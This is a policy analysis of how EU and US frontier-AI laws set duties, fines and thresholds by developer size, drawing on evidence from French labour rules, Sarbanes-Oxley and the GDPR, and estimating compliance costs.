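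The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower maximum for SMEs or small mid-caps. The reduction in Article 99 applies only to fines under that article.

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €5 billion in turnover can be fined up to €150 million. Below €500 million the €15 million cap applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, it is seven and a half times yearly sales. New York, Illinois and California, by contrast, set no fines for developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

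Article 101 gives small providers some protection, because fines must be proportionate and the Commission must consider the seriousness and length of the breach and any commitments the provider has made. *Recital 169* (Mishcon de Reya), one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, also mentions proportionality. But Article 101 lacks Article 99's requirement to consider a company's size, turnover and market share. A small provider would have to rely on the Commission's judgement or persuade the Court of Justice to reduce the fine.

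Legislators may have left out a lower maximum because they assumed that only large companies would develop such models. The omission is harder to explain after the Omnibus, which extended the reduction in Article 99 to more companies but added none to Article 101.

For example, suppose an SME with a turnover of €40 million sells a chatbot built on its own model. It could be fined up to €1.2 million for failing to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but up to €15 million for failing to document the model. The Commission would handle both cases.

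### Simpler compliance through the Code of Practice

Recital 109 of the Act says that compliance with the duties for AI models should take account of the provider's size, and that SMEs should have simplified ways to comply that do not cost too much. A recital helps a court interpret the law but cannot create an exemption that the articles don't contain.

Most such simplification would happen in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign it voluntarily and rely on it to show that they are meeting Articles 53 and 55. Those that don't sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way, at least until the EU has technical standards for these duties. The Code is therefore more useful to a small company than to a large one, because a laboratory with 60 employees will usually find it cheaper to follow an existing method than to design its own and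 defend it to the Commission, as Google can afford to do.

Article 56 requires the Code's performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. A small signatory might therefore send the AI Office shorter or less frequent reports on how it is carrying out its commitments. This requirement does not reduce the testing, risk mitigation or security that Article 55 requires.

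The Code's safety and security chapter says that simplified compliance should be possible for SMEs and small mid-caps, a year before the Omnibus brought small mid-caps into the Act. It also lets them ask the AI Office for help with some of the more demanding work, such as arranging outside evaluations. This could save a small company a significant amount of money if the AI Office has the staff to help.

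The Code holds small signatories to the same safety standard as large ones. A small company can shorten its report on a biological weapons test, but testing whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen takes about the same expertise regardless of the developer's size.

### A European developer above 10^25

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. Its investors have put in far more than €129 million, so its balance sheet is almost certainly over the limits for both SMEs and small mid-caps, but a company can qualify on turnover instead. Mistral would be a small mid-cap if it had fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million. It has been growing quickly, and if it has exceeded either figure for long enough, it belongs to neither class.

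Whether a developer counts as a small firm makes little difference if its model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The table shows a hypothetical company, similar to Mistral, at three stages of growth. At each stage it has €1 billion from investors and a model above that threshold.

| | 200 employees, €40 million turnover | 600 employees, €140 million turnover | 900 employees, €400 million turnover |
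|---|---|---|---|
| Size class | SME | Small mid-cap | Neither |
| Duties for the model | All of Articles 53 and 55 | The same | The same |
| Documentation for a high-risk system | Simplified | Simplified | Full |
| Maximum fine for breaching model duties | €15 million (37.5% of turnover) | €15 million (10.7%) | €15 million (3.75%) |
| Maximum fine for most breaches involving a system | €1.2 million | €4.2 million | €15 million |
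| Maximum fine for a prohibited use | €2.8 million | €35 million | €35 million |

The company can have €1 billion in the bank and still be an SME because it meets the turnover limit. If it also sells software for screening job applicants, it can use the simplified form and pay lower assessment fees, though it could easily afford the full version. For the model itself, it may get lighter reporting under the Code and perhaps some help from the AI Office.

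A €15 million fine would hurt this company but not ruin it, while the same fine could bankrupt a start-up that had spent most of its money on a $14 million training run. The Commission would presumably hesitate to impose the maximum on such a firm, but the start-up's lawyers and investors cannot count on that when they decide whether to release a model in Europe.

A company that stays below 10^25 operations avoids Article 55 unless the Commission designates its model, and if the model is open-source, the company can also skip the technical documentation. The EU's compute threshold therefore has its own cliff effect. A small company has more reason than a large one to stay below the threshold, because evaluation and security costs take a larger share of its budget. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations might cut it by a tenth to get under the threshold, which would probably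 make the model only slightly worse.

### Scaling the burden or removing it

The main argument for scaling duties to company size is that it helps small firms without exempting dangerous models. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, extend relief to small mid-caps "where appropriate" and only if the Act's level of protection stays the same. Under this approach, a small company can do less paperwork but must meet the same safety requirements. The regulator also learns about serious incidents at small laboratories and can fine those that hide them.

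Scaling procedures to firm size also reduces the cliff effect. A European developer that outgrows the SME category already has to meet all the duties for its models, so growth mainly changes its paperwork and the fines on its other products.

The argument against this approach is that firms can't easily predict what "proportionate" duties will require. A company below California's revenue threshold can read the statute and see which documents it doesn't have to write. A European SME that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations knows that it must evaluate the model to a state-of-the-art standard and that its size should be taken into account, but it doesn't know how much less work the Commission will accept. It may have to pay a lawyer to find out or, to be safe, do everything a large company does.

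Trade groups have mostly focused their complaints on relief for companies that sell AI systems. ACT, which represents small technology firms, told legislators that its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the extension of relief to small mid-caps but warns that gaps remain. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, objected that the original innovation support covered only SMEs and left out "a critical group" of companies.

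The European Commission had a similar reason for extending the relief. According to the Council of the EU, SMEs make up 99 percent of EU companies, so even the original Act offered help to almost every firm. The few companies left out included those that had successfully grown past the SME limit. The related law on small mid-caps is meant to keep duties from overwhelming firms once they pass that limit, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Small and mid-cap companies*.

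Extending support to larger firms leaves less for the smallest ones, because regulators have limited staff and sandboxes have limited places. A company with seven employees may wait longer if one with 700 has the same priority. Members of the European Parliament wanted the separate law to avoid diluting support for SMEs, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament committees endorse proposals for simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The same concern may explain why the AI Act still reserves priority in national sandboxes for SMEs.

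These extensions do little for a European company trying to compete with OpenAI or Google in general-purpose models. The Omnibus makes it cheaper for a medium-sized company to sell medical or recruitment software, but a company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations still has to pay for evaluations, risk mitigation and security. The Act leaves the Commission to decide how much the company's size should count.

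## US federal proposals that count AI spending as well as revenue

Under the state laws, a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing has only the basic duties, because the upper tier starts at $500 million in revenue. Two federal proposals from 2026 would also count spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would apply its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that exceed either one. Neither proposal is law, and in November the House bill's leading Democrat was rewriting it.

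### Why regulate the company

Debates about AI law usually weigh regulating models against regulating how people use them. In a paper on frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws should instead regulate large developers, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Regulating at the company level is attractive because companies make many safety decisions that aren't specific to one model. A company chooses how to protect its weights, who can use a model before release and whether to use that model in its own research. A law tied to a single training run affects these choices only indirectly, and a developer might avoid it by training differently.

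Spending also comes earlier than revenue. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion and trains a model that it doesn't sell for two years. In that time thieves could copy the weights, or staff could lose control of a model they were using internally. A spending test could cover the laboratory for most of this period, but a revenue test would not cover it until its sales reached the threshold. Revenue also depends on things that have little to do with capability, such as pricing and whether the company gives its model away.

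One objection to a spending test is that it measures effort rather than results. A skilled team may get more out of $300 million than a careless one gets out of $1 billion, and a company that copies published methods pays for little of the research behind them. The test is therefore better at identifying companies that advance the frontier than those that follow at lower cost, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede.

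Companies would also have to separate research from product work, which is hard when the same engineer improves models and fixes customers' software.

### The FRONTIER Act's double test

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first followed the states' approach in their discussion draft of 4 June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft defined large frontier developers as companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Seven weeks later they introduced its frontier safety rules as a separate bill with a different test.

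The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still uses 10^26 operations to decide who is a frontier developer. It then sets two higher tiers, based on what a developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the preceding 36 months:

- a large frontier developer had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures"
- a very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures

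The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the same figures. They are three-year totals, while the states' threshold is yearly, so the federal figures are lower than they look in comparison. A developer reaches the large tier by averaging $333 million in spending and about $17 million in revenue a year. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent five times the $1 billion figure on research computing in 2024 alone.

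For developers that train from scratch, building a frontier model already implies spending close to the threshold. At the earlier rate, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If final training runs account for 10 percent of a company's spending on research computing, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, the total is about $1.4 billion. At MiniMax's estimated 23 percent, the total is about $600 million, and the company might stay below the threshold, depending on its salaries and other costs.

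Developers would check on the first day of every month whether they count as large frontier developers. If the bill became law by the end of 2027, a laboratory founded in January 2028 that spent $100 million a month would reach $1 billion in spending at the end of October. If it had also trained a frontier model and earned more than $50 million by then, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 November. It would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework, a grace period that California's law does not give.

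### What counts as AI spending

The bill counts money paid or incurred for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how a company accounts for it, so a developer can't reduce the total by spreading the price of its chips over several years. But developers often use the same chips to train models and serve customers, and the bill doesn't explain how to divide their cost.

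Because the test uses actual spending, a discount lowers the total. A laboratory that pays a cloud company $700 million for computing worth $1.2 billion would count $700 million. SB 1047 avoided this by pricing computing at market rates.

The definition covers work on any AI, not just frontier models. The bank in the earlier example, with $20 billion in revenue and one model slightly above 10^26 operations, would usually have only the basic duties, which improves on SB 53. But if the bank also spent $300 million a year on fraud detection and credit models, its total AI spending could pass $1 billion in three years and put it in the large tier.

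The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule may contain a mistake. The state laws count companies that control a developer directly or through intermediaries. The Act mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly. A corporate group could then pay for research in the parent and train models in the subsidiary, and neither company's figures would show all of the group's AI spending. A court might read the clause to include direct control, but Congress could fix it by adding a few words.

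### The duties at each tier

Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; make no knowingly false statements in it; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with it; send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay fees |
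| Very large frontier developer | Retain a government-licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

For small developers, the biggest change from the state laws is enforcement. The main penalty clause applies to every frontier developer and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company with $20 million in revenue that hid an incident for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million. The California, New York and Illinois acts set no civil penalty for the same conduct by a company that size.

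The incident rule is also broader, because it requires developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. The government would therefore learn of a theft from a small laboratory while it could still respond.

The bill exempts small developers from outside checking and from the duty to have a framework. Their model reports must cover risk assessments carried out under the framework, but a company without one has none to list. A large developer's auditor checks whether it followed its framework. Only top-tier developers must have someone independent judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The bill defines that as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

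Emergency orders would apply to developers of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The federal government could not restrict a model on that ground in any other way. This limit may protect small developers too, since ARI (2026) complains that the Trump administration has been regularly blocking frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and small firms are the least able to fight an informal order.

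### Thresholds that can only go up

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation after a public comment period. The bill gives no power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to decide every two years whether an increase was justified, and any new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

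The bar on lowering thresholds fits badly with the criteria for adjusting them. The thresholds are supposed to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account more efficient algorithms and chips. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold. But if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, that would be a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

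A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both dollar figures, so the Under Secretary can exempt some companies by raising either one. If the Under Secretary raised the revenue figure from $50 million to $500 million and left the spending figure alone, a laboratory with $400 million in three-year revenue and $8 billion in spending would be subject only to the basic duties.

### Anthropic's "or"

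Anthropic (2026) published its own framework in June. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the computing needed for dangerous models falls.

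The $100 million revenue test in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 came from an earlier Anthropic proposal. That proposal would also have covered developers with $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. California's legislators left out the spending test and later raised the revenue figure to $500 million. The spending test would have covered most of the laboratories that SB 53's upper tier now misses.

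The table uses a hypothetical lab as its example, founded in January 2027 and training a frontier model in its first year. It assumes that Anthropic's test would use the previous calendar year.

| 1 January | AI spending, last year (last 36 months) | Revenue, last year (last 36 months) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $0.6 billion ($0.6 billion) | None | Basic duties | Not covered |
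| 2029 | $1.5 billion ($2.1 billion) | $10 million ($10 million) | Basic duties | Covered |
| 2030 | $3 billion ($5.1 billion) | $30 million ($40 million) | Basic duties | Covered |
| 2031 | $5 billion ($9.5 billion) | $400 million ($440 million) | Large | Covered |
| 2032 | $6 billion ($14 billion) | $2 billion ($2.4 billion) | Large | Covered |
| 2033 | $8 billion ($19 billion) | $4 billion ($6.4 billion) | Very large | Covered |

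By the start of 2030 the laboratory has spent $5.1 billion, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require it to have a safety framework because it has earned only $40 million. If its 2030 revenue is spread evenly over the year, it enters the large tier on 1 February 2030. Anthropic's test would cover it 13 months earlier. SB 53, which doesn't count spending, would not treat it as large until January 2032.

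Anthropic's proposal applies to developers that meet either its revenue test or its spending test, so it also covers a profitable company with a small research budget. A developer that earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $200 million a year on research would be covered. The FRONTIER Act would leave that developer with the basic duties because its spending over three years is only $600 million.

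The dollar amounts matter as much as whether the revenue and spending tests are joined by "and" or "or". A developer with a frontier model, $300 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in yearly spending would fall short of both of Anthropic's figures and have no duties at all, not even to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act uses three-year totals, which for this developer would be $900 million and $2.1 billion, so it would need a framework and a yearly audit.

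Anthropic's version could also cover some unexpected companies. If research on driving software counts, a carmaker that spends $1.2 billion a year on it would come under the full rules after training one general-purpose model with 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million. The FRONTIER Act's higher compute threshold would exclude it. Counting only revenue from AI would exclude the bank, but it brings back the problem of deciding how much of an advertising or software business is AI.

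### Who supports them

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic itself among the companies its proposal would cover, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The article notes that Anthropic has used such positions before to set itself apart from competitors that lobby against oversight. The proposal would let governments block dangerous releases and impose fines based on worldwide revenue, so it carries real risk for Anthropic. But a company that expects regulation anyway also gains if well-funded newcomers have the same duties, and they would, because the proposal covers developers that meet either the revenue or the AI spending threshold. ARI notes that Google and OpenAI have published federal blueprints too.

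The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present its thresholds as protection for smaller competitors. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would let smaller innovators get on with building technology. That is a fair description of the upper tiers, but a small company that trains a frontier model would still have the basic duties and could be fined for breaching them.

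Much of the published praise for the bill comes from *What They're Saying*, a list that Rep. Lori Trahan's office compiled and that includes no AI developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it by far the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though he sees flaws to fix and doubts that it will pass easily. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes its focus on a handful of companies. Fathom praises its market of independent verifiers. Both Fathom and AVERI, a research institute for AI verification and evaluation that is also on the list, work in the field that the bill would enlarge.

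Other supporters and critics care less about the thresholds than about state law. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but backed the July bill after its sponsors narrowed the limits on state laws, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI was less satisfied, calling for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

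### What would happen to the state carve-outs

Section 9(b) of the July bill would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new", because the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. California's and Illinois's bans on retaliation against employees would probably survive, since they don't concern any of the clause's three subjects.

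The clause has no size threshold. It protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model, including developers whose models are trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and who have no duties under the federal bill. The federal carve-out would therefore limit state regulation as well as federal. If California later found that much smaller models were dangerous, it could not require their developers to report incidents.

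The July text delays the framework and audit duties for a year after enactment but does not delay preemption, so a large developer could be free of the state requirements before the federal ones began. AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes section 9(b) to "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. State laws more protective than the federal one would stand. She has not released the full text, so it is unclear how to judge which law is more protective when the two cover different companies. SB 53 is stricter for companies with high revenue and modest research budgets, while the FRONTIER Act is stricter for many companies with low revenue and large research budgets.

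The table shows three invented frontier developers in California. The last column assumes each company must meet whichever duties are stricter for it.

| Yearly revenue and AI spending | California now | July bill | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million and $250 million | All state duties | Basic federal duties | All state duties |
| $100 million and $1 billion | Basic duties, no state fines | Large federal tier | Large federal tier |
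| $10 million and $2 billion | Basic duties, no state fines | Basic federal duties, with fines | Basic federal duties, with fines |

On that reading, a floor would have nearly the same effect as Anthropic's "or", because a company could fall under the upper tier of either law. The exception is a laboratory with almost no revenue, which would avoid both upper tiers. If courts compared whole laws instead, they might find a state law preempted even though it covered some companies more strictly. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide what counts as more protective.

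A floor would also let states set their own lower thresholds. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, which failed this year, had a $500 million tier like California's, and that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. It also reports that Fiefia objected to the June draft's three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no expiry date.

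At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. That may be true of the age-verification laws he mentioned, but it is a weak argument against the frontier laws, because they place no duties on a business that has never trained a model near 10^26 operations.

### Where the bills stand

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible House vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Neither account mentions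 changes to the revenue and spending thresholds.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers and could change its thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act appears to have no Senate counterpart. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a broader draft that would override only state laws that conflict with it. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes the draft's audits of high-risk systems for political bias but mentions no tiers based on developer size.

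## What firms did at earlier size thresholds, and what this says about AI challengers

Nobody has yet seen how AI developers behave near a threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, because the laws are new and cover few companies. Critics of carve-outs therefore use evidence from other industries. *More on SB 53* points to France, where many labour duties start at 50 employees, and warns that thresholds can reduce the number of companies that grow into challengers. Economists have closely studied the French threshold and a similar one in American securities law. Both affect thousands of companies, most of which are far smaller and grow far more slowly than an AI laboratory.

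### France's duties at 50 employees

Between 1995 and 2007, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the government monthly details of its labour contracts. Large layoffs also became more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from those years, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls gradually as size increases, but in these records it drops abruptly between 49 and 50 employees.

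To work out what the duties cost, they used a model in which better managers run larger firms. Each manager chooses the number of workers, n, that brings the most profit:

profit = output − w × n, with up to 49 workers

profit = output − w × τ × n − F, with 50 or more

Here w is the wage, τ is a factor that makes every worker more expensive, and F is a fixed cost. A manager who would otherwise employ 52 people is better off stopping at 49, while one who would employ 200 accepts the extra cost. In one illustration, where τ adds 1 percent to labour costs and F is 7 percent of one worker's wage, no firm chooses a size between 49 and 60.

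A fixed cost makes firms cluster at 49 workers and leaves a gap just above that size, but it does not shrink firms far above the threshold. A cost per worker has the same effects and also makes all the larger firms smaller. The French data fit the second pattern, and Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

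That loss is measured against an economy that has no such duties at any size, so it isn't the effect of the exemption alone. It comes mostly from unemployment, which the duties cause when wages can't fall to offset them. A legislature can't tell from this figure whether to extend the duties to firms with 20 employees or abolish them.

The size of the French loss does not apply to frontier AI because a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, which corresponds to F rather than τ. In the French model, such a cost would hold back only companies close to the threshold.

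Some of the clustering at 49 may also come from firms under-reporting their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compares the headcounts that employers declare on tax forms with social security records, which list each employee. The peak at 49 appears in the declarations but not in the social security data. They conclude that many employers under-reported their size and kept growing, because false declarations carried no real penalty and the legal definition of headcount was hard for outsiders to check. Whether a firm had a works council or a profit-sharing scheme depended on the size it declared.

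Garicano and colleagues had also tried the social security data. They found a less distinct drop at 50 employees but a similar cost, because their estimate relies mostly on the shortage of firms at larger sizes. The dispute over the cost is unresolved, but the evidence of under-reporting is persuasive. Where the regulator relies on a company's own count, misreporting is easier than staying small. This matters for AI because a developer's count of its training operations is about as hard for outsiders to check as a French firm's headcount.

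### The $75 million threshold in American securities law

The closest precedent for Illinois's audit duty is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires managers to assess the company's internal controls over its accounts, and an outside auditor to report on them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million more time to comply. The Commission postponed the deadline several more times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's report.

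Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether the delay gave companies a reason to stay small. Among companies with a market value of up to $150 million, they compared those that had the extra time with those that didn't. They made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the law existed, to remove differences unrelated to it. The sample contained 6,946 yearly observations.

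After the delay, companies with extra time were 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later than the earlier pattern would predict. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter. The Commission measured float on the last day of that quarter, so a temporary fall in the share price was enough to keep a company below the threshold.

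Crossing the threshold was also hard to reverse. Until December 2005, a company that had crossed it could leave the group subject to stricter rules only after its float and revenue had both stayed below $25 million for two years. The state AI laws have no such waiting period, so a developer loses less by crossing $500 million once.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured the effects of compliance by comparing companies whose float was just above $75 million in 2004 with those just below, assuming they were otherwise alike. Some companies had manipulated their float to stay below the threshold, so he used each company's 2002 float, from before there was any reason to manipulate it, to predict which side it would have been on. Compliance made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended, but it also lowered the market value of small companies. Gao and colleagues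 cite an earlier version of his paper as finding that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year.

A later study with much more data found a weaker response. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and counted the companies in each $1 million band. He fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold to estimate how many companies would normally fall just below it. There was no excess before 2003, but from 2003 onwards there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the curve predicted, or about 13 percent more.

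Nearly all the excess was in the years up to 2009. It virtually disappeared after 2010, even though the exemption had just become permanent and so should have been more valuable. Dharmapala takes this as a reason to doubt that the burden is large now, but admits that companies may instead find it expensive to hold down their float.

A different risk for AI is that the first audits could easily be the most expensive. The first companies to comply with section 404 competed for a small number of qualified auditors, and detailed auditing rules appeared only in March 2004, months before the larger companies had to comply. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and few people anywhere have experience auditing a frontier developer. A company expecting to pass $500 million around then would have the most to gain from waiting a year.

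The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also suggests that California's carve-out may last longer than *More on SB 53* predicts. A delay that the Commission first described as temporary became a permanent exemption after years of lobbying by small businesses.

### The GDPR, which exempts few small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has almost no size carve-out. Companies with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping, but the main duties apply to companies of any size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers of technology, such as advertising and visitor statistics, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

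Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, websites had cut their use of suppliers by about 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the supplier market became about 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of 2018 these changes had faded overall but persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

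This supports the worry that a uniform rule can favour the largest companies, but the mechanism is mostly absent from the frontier AI laws. A website can be liable for how its suppliers handle personal data, so it had a reason to choose suppliers it trusted. A business that buys access to a frontier model takes on no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though it might still prefer a supplier with a published framework and a clean audit. If so, the exemption would be less useful to a challenger, which might choose to meet the full duties to win customers. The study also can't show whether exempting small suppliers would have helped them, since websites may have cared more about reputation than about legal duties.

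### Where AI developers might cluster

Dharmapala estimates that companies avoiding the $75 million threshold reduced their float by up to $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent. If AI developers were willing to give up the same share of revenue, only those that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $508 million would hold back. A company passes through that range once, and how likely it is to finish a calendar year there depends on its growth:

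chance = ln(508 ÷ 500) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A company whose revenue grows 10 percent a year has about a 1 in 6 chance of ending some year inside the range. The chance is about 1 in 70 if revenue triples every year and about 1 in 145 if it grows tenfold. Perhaps five to eight companies are above both thresholds today, and only a few more are likely to cross each year, so clustering at $500 million would be rare and almost impossible to detect.

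Clustering is more plausible at the compute threshold than at the revenue threshold, because a developer can choose the size of a training run directly but can't choose its sales. Take a software company with $2 billion in revenue and no frontier model. A training run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations would make it a large frontier developer with every duty, while a run of 0.99 × 10^26 would leave it with none. The smaller run would produce nearly the same model and cost slightly less. Turning away 3 percent of its customers would cost the company $60 million in revenue.

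For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, crossing 10^26 operations brings only the lighter tier's duties, so the jump in obligations is smaller. Established companies that are new to AI still face the full jump. In both cases, competition weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold, because a company that wants to match the leaders will usually need far more than 10^26 operations.

### What compliance might cost

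There seems to be no published estimate of what these duties cost a frontier developer. The trade associations quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) complained of significant costs but gave no figure. Financial audits provide a rough comparison.

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a share of revenue, from data that the Government Accountability Office compiled. Companies that filed internal-control reports in 2004 paid these shares:

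| Market value | 2003, before the reports | 2004, with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64% | 1.14% |
| $75–250 million | 0.29% | 0.56% |
| $250–500 million | 0.18% | 0.40% |
| $500–700 million | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| $700 million to $1 billion | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% |

The 2003 column covers companies in general, so the two columns don't track exactly the same companies. They still show that much of an audit's cost is fixed. The smallest companies paid about nine times as large a share of revenue as the largest, both before and after the reports. Fees rose by a similar proportion for both groups, but the increase was 0.5 percent of revenue for the smallest companies and 0.06 percent for the largest.

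A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue would almost certainly be worth over $1 billion. It would pay $650,000 a year at that group's rate of 0.13 percent of revenue, or $5.7 million at the smallest companies' rate of 1.14 percent. Gao and colleagues also report a widely cited figure from the American Electronics Association, which put the total cost of complying with section 404, including staff time, at about 0.5 percent of revenue for multibillion-dollar companies and close to 3 percent for small ones. On revenue of $500 million, those rates would come to $2.5 million and $15 million. The association's members had to pay these costs, so its figure may be too high.

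A safety audit covers fewer subjects than a financial one, but it has no settled standards and few experienced practitioners. It is possible to build an estimate from the work involved instead, using assumed rates:

paperwork = 2 full-time staff × $500,000 = $1 million

audit = 5 auditors × 600 hours × $500 = $1.5 million

total = $2.5 million a year

The total is 2.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, which is roughly the price of 10^26 operations, and 0.5 percent of $500 million in revenue. If the audit cost $5 million, as in the earlier Illinois example, the yearly total would be $6 million, or 6 percent of the run and 1.2 percent of revenue. California requires no audit, so a developer would pay only the $1 million for paperwork, or 1 percent of the run and 0.2 percent of revenue.

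These totals exclude the cost of safety tests. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and laboratory time, and could cost more than everything else combined. But each developer sets its own standards, and for one that would have tested anyway, the only added cost is writing up the results.

The totals also leave out fines. The trade associations objected in their letter on SB 53 that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. A fine that large would double a year's paperwork costs in California, though the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

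### How long a successful challenger stays exempt

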